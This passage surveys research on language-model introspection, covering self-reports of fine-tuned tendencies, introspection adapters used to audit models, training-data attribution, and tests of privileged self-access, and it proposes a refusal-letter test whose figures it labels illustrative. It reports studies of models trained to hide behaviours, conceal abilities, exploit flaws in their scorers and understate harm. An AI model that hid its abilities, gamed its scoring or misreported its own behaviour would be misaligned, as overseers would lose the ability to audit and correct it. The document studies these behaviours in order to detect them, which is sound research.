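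In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models. Some models learned to prefer gambles, some to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which they had to get a person to say a target word without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether they write secure or insecure code, and counted the answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

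| What the model learned | After a minimal change to one layer | After a larger change to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| To prefer gambles | 100% | 100% |
| To write insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| To make someone say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| To make someone say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Some of these questions offer only two answers, so a model could often be right by luck. The researchers could also reproduce nearly all the self-reports by adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activity as it ran. Fine-tuning may therefore have pushed the model towards everything associated with risk, including the word "risk", without giving it any way to examine its own choices. The lists for gambling and insecure code had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against a general ability to report on oneself. The self-reports were still mostly accurate.

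A model's self-description can also change when its behaviour changes back. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). The harmful versions rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves.

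All these models had just learned one strong tendency. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine tests on 12 model versions and found that models do much worse at describing their ordinary behaviour. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. The models had to predict rates like these from a description of the situation. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, which is close to useless. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation only to 0.24.

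The two kinds of test measure different abilities, since a model could correctly report that it tends to take risks without being able to predict which situations make it take more. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated their harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

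### Decision weights instilled by fine-tuning

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more precise descriptions. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted total, as in the standard model that Morris and colleagues used for people. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. The training data never included the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

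The researchers then had each model make another 50 choices for each character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to imagine choosing and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the learned weights.

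| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted weights, after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already had, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

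The first row shows that a model without the training could not guess the weights. For the third row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups, so the models had to report weights they had not been given.

This training might have taught the models to report only implanted weights. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues tested the models on another 100 characters with new types of choice, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The models had not been trained on these choices, so they had to rely on what they had already learned about the characters. The researchers inferred the weights from 100 choices per character and compared them with the models' reports. The improvement in the last row suggests that training in self-report also improves reports of weights that were not implanted.

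That evidence is weaker than the evidence from implanted weights, because common sense could help the model here. If a model chooses cereals for Jean Valjean using general beliefs about what people like, it can use the same beliefs to guess its weights. The training may have partly taught it to turn such beliefs into numbers.

The correlations also reveal less about the sizes of the weights than they seem to. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gave every attribute the right sign but the same size would have a correlation of about 0.87. A model could therefore reach 0.75 mainly by correctly reporting whether each attribute counted for or against an option.

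Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have made the models disposed to describe the weights. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that training can improve models' predictions about themselves without giving them a consistent advantage over other models.

### A loose comparison with people

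Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations are similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Unlike the people, the trained models had practised with correct answers, so it is fairer to compare the people with the models before that practice. The models' correlations were then 0.54 and 0.50, well below 0.80 and slightly below the 0.57 for people choosing films.

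Even that comparison is loose, because the correlations were calculated differently. Each person described nine of their own weights, and the human figures average one correlation per person. Each model described five weights for each of 100 invented characters, and the researchers calculated one correlation across all 500. People could also remember the choices they had just made, while the models were not shown any of theirs. The figures show that both people and models can report weights far better than chance, but they don't show which is more accurate.

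### Training one adapter to make many models report

Plunkett and colleagues already knew which attributes to ask about. An auditor looking for a hidden tendency usually doesn't. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, therefore trained models to answer open questions about their own behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model. The method works as follows:

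1. Start with one model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.
2. Fine-tune many copies of it, each with a known behaviour. The full collection had 682 copies in eight groups. One played down fire risks, another added mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home.
3. Write a first-person description of each copy's behaviour, as the correct answer to general questions about unusual habits.
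4. Train a single adapter on many copies together, so that attaching it to any of them makes that copy describe its own behaviour.
5. Train the adapter further to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones, using copies held back from step 4.
6. Attach the adapter to a model that played no part in the training, and ask the same kinds of question.

All the copies share one adapter and are asked similar questions, so the adapter can't memorise one answer and has to use something that differs between the copies. Adding a single list of numbers at one layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct reports, which suggests that the model already contained the information in a form it could easily put into words.

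Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on models that other researchers had trained in different ways:

| Models tested | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models with a hidden behaviour, trained not to admit it | An AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to comply with harmful requests in cipher | The compliance was among five predictions 57.8% of the time | None reported |
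| 1 model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, with 52 known habits | It admitted 16 habits | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to hide their abilities | 33.0% of responses reported hidden abilities | 15.8% for models that did not hide theirs |

The 59% figure is generous because the investigator could make ten predictions and needed only one to be right. When asked directly, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description. The model with 52 habits never stated the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores. An auditor would have had a list of apparently separate faults without their common cause.

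False reports are a serious problem. If one model in ten hid its abilities and an auditor questioned every model equally often, then at the rates in the table, only about 19% of the reports of hidden abilities would come from models that hide them. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. Its reports also depend on the mix of copies used to train it. Including the harmless role-playing copies lowered the rate at which some of the 56 models reported their harmful traits from 40.5% to 25.6%.

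The adapter is also better at finding recent changes than older tendencies. For two behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 22% and 26% in models that acquired them after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% in models that had them from the start. A bank that buys a finished model may care most about the older tendencies.

Without the adapter, though, three Qwen3 models of different sizes each reported correctly less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, the rate on new behaviours of familiar types rose with model size, from 37.7% for the smallest to 77.3% for the largest. Betley and colleagues found that models can report learned behaviours without being trained to do so. Shenoy and colleagues call this ability unreliable, and these figures support them.

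### Side effects that nobody implanted

Developers rarely choose a harmful behaviour and train a model to have it. More often, they fine-tune a model for some ordinary purpose and weaken its safeguards by accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can report such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and gave them and the originals 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how far each response complied with a harmful request. For each category, they defined

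shift = average rating after fine-tuning − average rating before

A positive shift means the model became riskier. The researchers trained adapters to report the shifts, then tested them on models and categories left out of training. They also designed an adapter that processes the original model's activity separately from the changes fine-tuning made to that activity. The table shows how often each method correctly reported that a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

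| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Ask the fine-tuned model | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Simple classifier that reads the model's activity | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
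| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models' reports about themselves were worse than random guesses. The new adapter did much better, but for Gemma in new categories it was less than one percentage point better than always giving the same answer. When the models were familiar and only the categories were new, the simple classifier did better on average than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores alone show no clear practical advantage for self-reports. However, an adapter can also describe what changed, and both adapters' descriptions were better than the unaided models'. Side effects seem much harder to report than implanted behaviours, although the two studies measured success differently.

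### Attribution to training data

Even a perfect description of a tendency doesn't explain why training produced it. Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples responsible. For a training example *z*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, define the effect of removing it as

*f*(θ₋*z*) − *f*(θ)

Here θ is the weights after training on all the data, θ₋*z* is the weights after training on everything except *z*, and *f* is a measure of the behaviour. This is a counterfactual like the one about £45,000, but it changes the training data instead of the loan application.

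Checking it directly means training the model again for every example or group of examples removed, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula, called an influence function, for a document *d* and a model's answer *q*:

influence = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

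*L* measures the model's error, and ∇*L* describes how that error responds to small changes in each weight. *H* describes how those responses change as the weights change. The score is high when weight changes that would help the model predict the document would also help it produce the answer.

Even these estimates take a lot of computation and are often poor. *STRIDE (2026)* tested them on models with up to 1.38 billion weights, trained on up to 18.2 billion words and word fragments, and used 256 subsets of the data to establish the true effects. For the largest model, the estimates from two existing methods had correlations of only about 0.07 and 0.11 with the true effects, and some other methods were too slow to finish. The paper's new method did better and was about ten times as fast as the best earlier one, but even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

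Tracing a fact to its training documents is also harder when it appears in many of them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. When each fact came from one document, a leading method ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each came from 50 documents, the method found fewer than 10% of those documents. Another method's score fell less, from 70% to 45%.

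Repetition also makes the question itself harder, as with the two arsonists in the forest. If 50 documents teach a fact, the model may still learn it even if any one of them is removed. Removing each one separately would then suggest that none mattered, although removing all 50 together would show that they did.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the methods' failure to the usual measure of error. This measure multiplies a word's contribution by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct word. When the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is close to 1, the words it learned the fact from contribute almost nothing. The researchers removed this factor and scored each document by its most relevant words instead of averaging over all of them. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But an ordinary word search also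 did well, because the invented facts used distinctive words. The data behind a tendency such as excessive caution might have no such words in common.

A high influence score also doesn't guarantee that a training example matters in the way it seems to. *Under the Influence (2026)* found that influential examples in pre-training data were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* cites evidence that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples.

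Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Targeting individual words and their immediate context cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Scores for whole documents had mixed toxic passages with common words and harmless text.

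### Tracing a habit and training again

The most convincing explanations come from identifying a pattern in the training data, changing it, and retraining the model. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* for Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its training data. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 could wrongly reply that he didn't invent it.

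To trace such a habit, a program finds training responses that resemble the faulty one, then looks for features that their prompts share with the user's question. Here the habit came from about 250 examples that taught the model to reject false premises, such as the one in a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Although these examples made up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning data, the model had apparently learned from them to reject the form of the question rather than the false claim.

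Murray and colleagues then trained new versions of the model with different amounts of this data. The models rejected true inventions less often when the researchers removed the examples or added questions about true inventions with correct answers, and they still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that these examples contributed to the problem, and it identifies two ways to repair the model. Other data contributed too, since removing the rest of the dataset the examples came from also made the model contradict people less.

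The cause may also be the way developers score a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning makes a model's highly scored responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), several of the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins in metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent with that personality as without it.

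OpenAI compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the personality was higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit of using these words had also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI removed the score and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and acquired the habit too. The explanation is detailed and plausible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the score, so the causal evidence is weaker than for Tülu 3.

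Tracing a behaviour to individual steps of reinforcement learning is less reliable. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause and trained a small model three times from different starting points. Ranking the training steps only by the size of the changes they called for, ignoring the behaviour itself, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance at finding the cause. In two of the three runs, this matched or beat the best method designed for the task. A method can therefore look successful merely because it picks out the steps that called for the largest changes.

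### "I tend to do this" and "I do this because of that data"

Developers produced both explanations above by examining training records. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having the model itself state the source. The researchers gave each of five training datasets its own tag and trained models to add the right tag to a response when a developer asked for it. On new questions, the models chose the right tag about 96% of the time. An outside classifier with no access to the models' internal activity was right about 98% of the time.

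These tags show which dataset a question and its answer belong with, but they don't show whether the model would have answered differently without that dataset. The models also learned the tags during training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model could name its sources. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported weights for new characters without being given those weights, whereas these models needed explicit labels for every source.

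There is repeated evidence that models can describe some tendencies they learned only from examples, though these models have usually been trained to do so and often give false reports. There is little evidence that a model can say which data gave it a tendency unless developers have taught it to label its sources.

There is also reason to doubt that ordinary models could reliably explain where their learned tendencies came from, because training changes the weights but doesn't normally record which example caused each change. If training on repayment records and training on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers produced exactly the same weights, the model would give the same account of its origins in both cases, and that account would be wrong or incomplete in at least one of them. The bank could ask the model whether it tends to refuse people on low incomes and check the answer. To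 find out why the model learned that tendency, the bank would have to look at the training records and, ideally, train the model again with different ones.

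## Whether a system knows more about itself than an observer does

A bank that wants to know whether its language model tends to refuse people on low incomes can ask the model, or ask a second model that has studied the first one's decisions. If the second model describes the tendency equally well, the first model's explanation may still be true and easy to obtain, but the bank could have learned the same thing from the second. If the first model does better than an outside model with the same evidence, it may have privileged access to information about itself.

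### What privileged access means for a machine

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people have some way of grasping their own mental states that nobody else can use. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. Hungry people know they are hungry without observing themselves, while others have to judge from their faces or words. For a language model, they define strict privileged access to a quantity by two conditions:

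1. An outside observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably work the quantity out.
2. The model can, because its internal states encode it.

This definition compares the model only with observers who read text. Engineers can also inspect a model's activity, and an exact copy of a model would have the same access as the original. A model's privileged access is therefore an advantage only over observers who are limited to reading text.

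### The two-model test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the test that later studies use. It works as follows:

1. Train model A to predict its own behaviour. For example, the researchers give it the start of a sentence and ask what the second character of its continuation would be.
2. Train model B on the same number and mix of examples, all of them about A.
3. Ask both models to predict A's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

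If A relied only on the training examples, it should have no consistent advantage over B. The questions concern a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could simply complete the sentence. Neither model is allowed to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
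| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being generally more capable. The 2025 version of Binder and colleagues' paper also reports that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, and even the best models were wrong about themselves half the time.

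The models also became better at predicting how likely their own behaviour was, although the training data gave only the most likely behaviour, without its probability. On a task about naming animals, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points when Llama predicted itself, but only to 21.3 when GPT-4o predicted Llama.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of the paper, a sceptic suggests that the model has only learned to answer a simpler question, such as "What is the third letter of the answer?" The reply is that a model shows at least minimal introspection if it gets this right when other models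 would answer differently.

The two sides largely agree about the process but disagree about what to call it. A model that can predict it would answer "Fuji" can't necessarily explain why. The test can show that a model predicts its own outputs unusually well, but it doesn't show what caused them, which is what a bank needs to know about a refusal. Binder and colleagues also concede that the outsider's failure to predict the answer doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the data.

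### Explaining causes inside the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models about causes in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations. Barez and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability lists this among the field's core hypotheses.

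One task used sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another task, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen to the answer without it. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

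| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if part of the internal activity changes? | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| What happens if the hint is removed? | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The second row is more relevant to explaining decisions because models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but it did so in about half.

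Results on a third task complicate the idea that a model has special access to itself. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70.3. On a harder version that used the model's full activity instead of single features, the two Llamas scored 49.7 and 49.3, and Qwen scored 21.1.

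Some outsiders were also at a disadvantage because the activity they had to describe was in an unfamiliar format. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 on the harder version when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activity. Training the conversion step beforehand raised its score to 33.8. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers do better when their internal activity resembles the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity, so a closely related model can share it. This is quite different from the philosophers' idea of a method that only the subject can use.

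The researchers left each target model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it, so the explanations came from a slightly altered version of the model rather than from the model itself.

### Keeping up with changed behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, which may make the explanations it learned out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. They took the correct answers from the model as it was before this training. A penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but it still drifted somewhat.

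The revealing cases are those where the old and new behaviour need different explanations. In these cases, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral verdicts on stories that the prompt framed in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the model explained its old behaviour better than its new one.

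Qwen could also learn to explain its own behaviour from explanations of a different model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's training explanations with ones that were correct for Llama 3.1 8B. These matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. After this training, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, which the two-model test can't reveal. They swapped internal activity between prompts and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation partly reuses the computation that produces the answer.

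Binder and colleagues had found a weaker version of the effect. After GPT-4o learned to predict itself, they changed its behaviour by training it on another model's answers. On prompts where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Both experiments compare a model's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Neither gives an outside model equally good evidence about the new behaviour, so they can't rule out that an outside model with that evidence would also have tracked the change. Guo and colleagues checked that the new behaviour hadn't become easier for any model to explain, and they call the effect a potentially stronger kind of privileged access. The effect could be useful in practice, because a bank that updated its model might not need to collect new training explanations each time. But each model in Guo and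 colleagues' study learned only one narrow type of explanation.

### Explanations without special training

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from models that had not been trained to explain themselves. They measured how well these explanations helped an observer predict the model that gave them. They then replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in the observer's accuracy.

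| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations provided more gain than those of outsiders, even stronger ones, but the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% as much. Part of the difference may come from the models' reasoning traces, which the outsiders couldn't see. Gemma 3, which doesn't write a trace, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest.

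Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were slightly better, by two to four points, than those from outside models that happened to agree with it. They conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the outside models had no training on the model's other decisions. An outside model that had studied thousands of those decisions might have closed the gap.

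### Where the advantage disappeared

Chatbots have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Earlier researchers had found that a model could correctly report its own temperature after writing a sentence. Aoki and colleagues describe how Song and colleagues tested whether this was introspection. Whatever the setting, the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

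This is good evidence that the reports relied on the style of the text. It is weaker evidence against privileged access in general, because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network may have had no direct information about the setting.

Knowledge of grammar is a fairer test, since the model must have learned it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged access to what they know about language. They also object to the two-model test because two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, without either introspecting. Binder and colleagues tested in both directions, which rules out a difference in general ability but not these other differences. Closely related models scored well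 in Li and colleagues' study, which makes the objection more plausible.

Aoki and colleagues tried to remove every clue from the text by having models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the researchers gave the model a score based on its internal activity, such as how positive a classifier judged that activity to be. The models were told only to raise the score. Across four models and three datasets, any effects were small and inconsistent. However, the experiment tests whether models can control an internal state, and a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

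Karvonen and colleagues report the result that conflicts most directly with the positive ones. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether editing a prompt would change a behaviour found in realistic conversations. One copy of each model learned from 23,944 examples about itself, and another copy learned from the same number about the other model. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself.

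Binder and colleagues found that a model had a clear advantage over an outsider in their main test, which covered simple properties of short outputs. They found no advantage on questions about hints and excessive agreement with the user, where the model scored 74.5% and the outsider 76.5%. Karvonen and colleagues cite the paper as finding no privileged access, while other papers cite it as finding privileged access. Each description is accurate for part of the paper.

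### What could reconcile the results

The length of the output that a model has to predict may explain much of the disagreement. If models predict themselves by simulation, a single letter or word should be much easier to predict than several paragraphs. Binder and colleagues report that their models struggled with longer outputs, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Li and colleagues found a large advantage in their hint test, which concerned only the model's next word or word fragment. Guo and colleagues' weakest result was for refusals, which a judge had to identify from a whole response. Karvonen and colleagues asked about whole responses to real conversations and found no advantage.

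The studies also gave the outsider different evidence. In the main test by Binder and colleagues, the outsider had to predict an answer it had never seen. In the prompt-edit study, both models read the full conversation, including the response they had to explain. That text seems to have contained most of the useful evidence, because Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models, or slightly better, without any training on the target. Private information can add less when the public information is already this good.

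Training matters too, but it isn't enough. Without it, models predicted their own behaviour about as badly as if they had always guessed the most common answer, and they almost never recognised the effect of a hint. The main exception is the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models extensively and still found no advantage. They suggest that on such varied tasks both models may first have to learn the target's general habits, and that private information might help only after that. If so, more training data should eventually produce a gap between the two.

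They also suggest that the effect is fragile. Li and colleagues used versions of the same two models and found a large advantage with hints, whereas Binder and colleagues used hints with a different pair and found none. Neither the length of the output nor the amount of training obviously explains that difference.

A loan decision is a single word, so a language model that makes such decisions is well placed to predict its own. With training, it might be better than an unrelated model at predicting whether a higher income would have changed a refusal. It is less likely to have an advantage in explaining a long conversation with an applicant, where an outsider can read the same transcript. If the bank kept an earlier version of the model, that version might explain the current one almost as well as the current one explains itself.

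## How a test would be built and how much to require

Suppose a bank's language model decides loan applications and also writes the letters that explain its refusals. A regulator can't tell from the letters alone whether they are faithful, so it needs some refusals whose cause is already known. The test then has six steps:

1. Choose one behaviour and one audience, such as refusals and the people who receive them.
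2. Find cases in which a known factor decided the outcome, and similar cases in which the same factor made no difference.
3. Ask for an explanation in the way the audience would ask.
4. Count how often the explanation names the factor in each group of cases.
5. Ask an outsider to explain the same cases, and score the outsider's answers in the same way.
6. Count the explanations that mislead a reader, and report that number next to the average.

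### Finding a known cause

Planting a cue in the prompt is the cheapest way to give a model's answer a known cause. Hase and Potts (2026) report in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that a small experiment of this kind, including training a model, cost about $6.25 and took two and a half hours. They used questions with only two possible answers, so any change of answer moved either towards the cue or away from it.

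Researchers can test explanations of learned behaviour by implanting a tendency through fine-tuning, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their invented characters. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a tool that detects an implanted tendency may not help with ordinary behaviour.

Tests that measure the effect of prompt edits, such as renaming "max" and "min" in the script that Gemma misread, start from something the model already does. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $2 per behaviour with a leading model as investigator, and at less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. In one of their cases, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model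 picked it in 4 of 30. Nobody had planted this position effect, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers overlooked the same influence on their own choices.

The comparison cases need as much care as the causes. When Karvonen and colleagues tested models with hints, they kept only responses that agreed with the hint. In half of them the hint had changed the answer, and in the other half the model would have given that answer anyway, so an observer could not tell the two groups apart from the answer alone. They acknowledge a weakness in this design. Models are more often right when they would have given the hinted answer anyway, so an observer who knows the correct answer has a clue about which group a response belongs to.

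Hase and Potts found that a model's reasoning became noticeably more faithful when the prompt described how they would test it. A bank's model might therefore write more faithful letters for an examiner than for applicants. The examiner should use the bank's normal instructions and not mention the test.

### A protocol for refusal letters

The following test combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has run it. Researchers would write 2,000 invented loan applications in which income, debts, employment history and postcode vary independently. They would make a second version of each application with one of the four details changed, then run each version through the system 30 times. That takes 120,000 runs, but each produces only a yes or a no.

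They keep the applications that the model usually refuses. A detail counts as a cause if changing it lowers the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a non-cause if changing it moves the rate by 15 points or less. They discard everything in between, then draw 75 causes and 75 non-causes for each detail, 600 cases in all, and collect one letter for each case.

A judge who doesn't know which cases are which decides whether each letter gives the detail as a reason for the refusal. An outside model reads the same applications and decisions, but not the letters, and writes its own explanations. Finally, a reader predicts whether the tested model would also refuse the changed application, once without an explanation and once with one.

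The results might look like this. **All the figures are illustrative.**

| | The model's letters | The outside model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named income when it was a cause (75 cases) | 92% | 72% |
| Named debts when they were a cause (75) | 80% | 64% |
| Named employment history when it was a cause (75) | 60% | 48% |
| Named the postcode when it was a cause (75) | 8% | 16% |
| Named the cause, all four details (300) | 60% | 50% |
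| Named a detail that was not a cause (300) | 20% | 20% |
| Reader's prediction went from wrong to right (600) | 96 | 84 |
| Reader's prediction went from right to wrong (600) | 36 | 42 |

On average, the letters beat the outside model by ten percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance with 300 cases. But they identified the postcode in only 6 of the 75 refusals it had caused, while the outside model identified it in 12. That difference could easily be chance. With 75 cases, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 points either way, against about 6 with 300. A regulator who cares mainly about postcodes should therefore test more refusals caused by postcode.

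The letters also raised the reader's accuracy by ten points, because they corrected 96 wrong predictions and made 36 correct ones wrong. Hase and Potts call the first kind of explanation actively helpful and the second actively harmful. An applicant who received one of the 36 harmful letters would have been better off without it, and the average gain would not show that.

The researchers chose the cases so that the postcode decided the refusal in half of them, which prevents anyone from scoring well by always giving the same answer. The table therefore doesn't show how often a postcode decides real refusals.

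Counting false alarms matters for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 conversations in which a user had asked another model to judge a personal dispute and had given an opinion first. Asked why the model had reached its verdict, Opus attributed it to the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference. Opus would have had a perfect score if the researchers had counted only the cases where the opinion was a real cause. When they asked instead whether removing the opinion would change Qwen3-8B's verdict, Opus recognised 67% of the real causes and raised false alarms in 12% of the other cases. The same observer can therefore look useless or fairly good depending on the question.

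### When results on planted cues don't carry over

Hase and Potts trained models to reason more faithfully. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. If the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on rewritten versions that passed. For planted cues, they scored the result as

√(share of real causes detected × share of non-causes correctly left out)

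The reported gain was 35 points with planted cues. On a set of logic problems, the share of real causes that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. With more ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the gain was 2 points.

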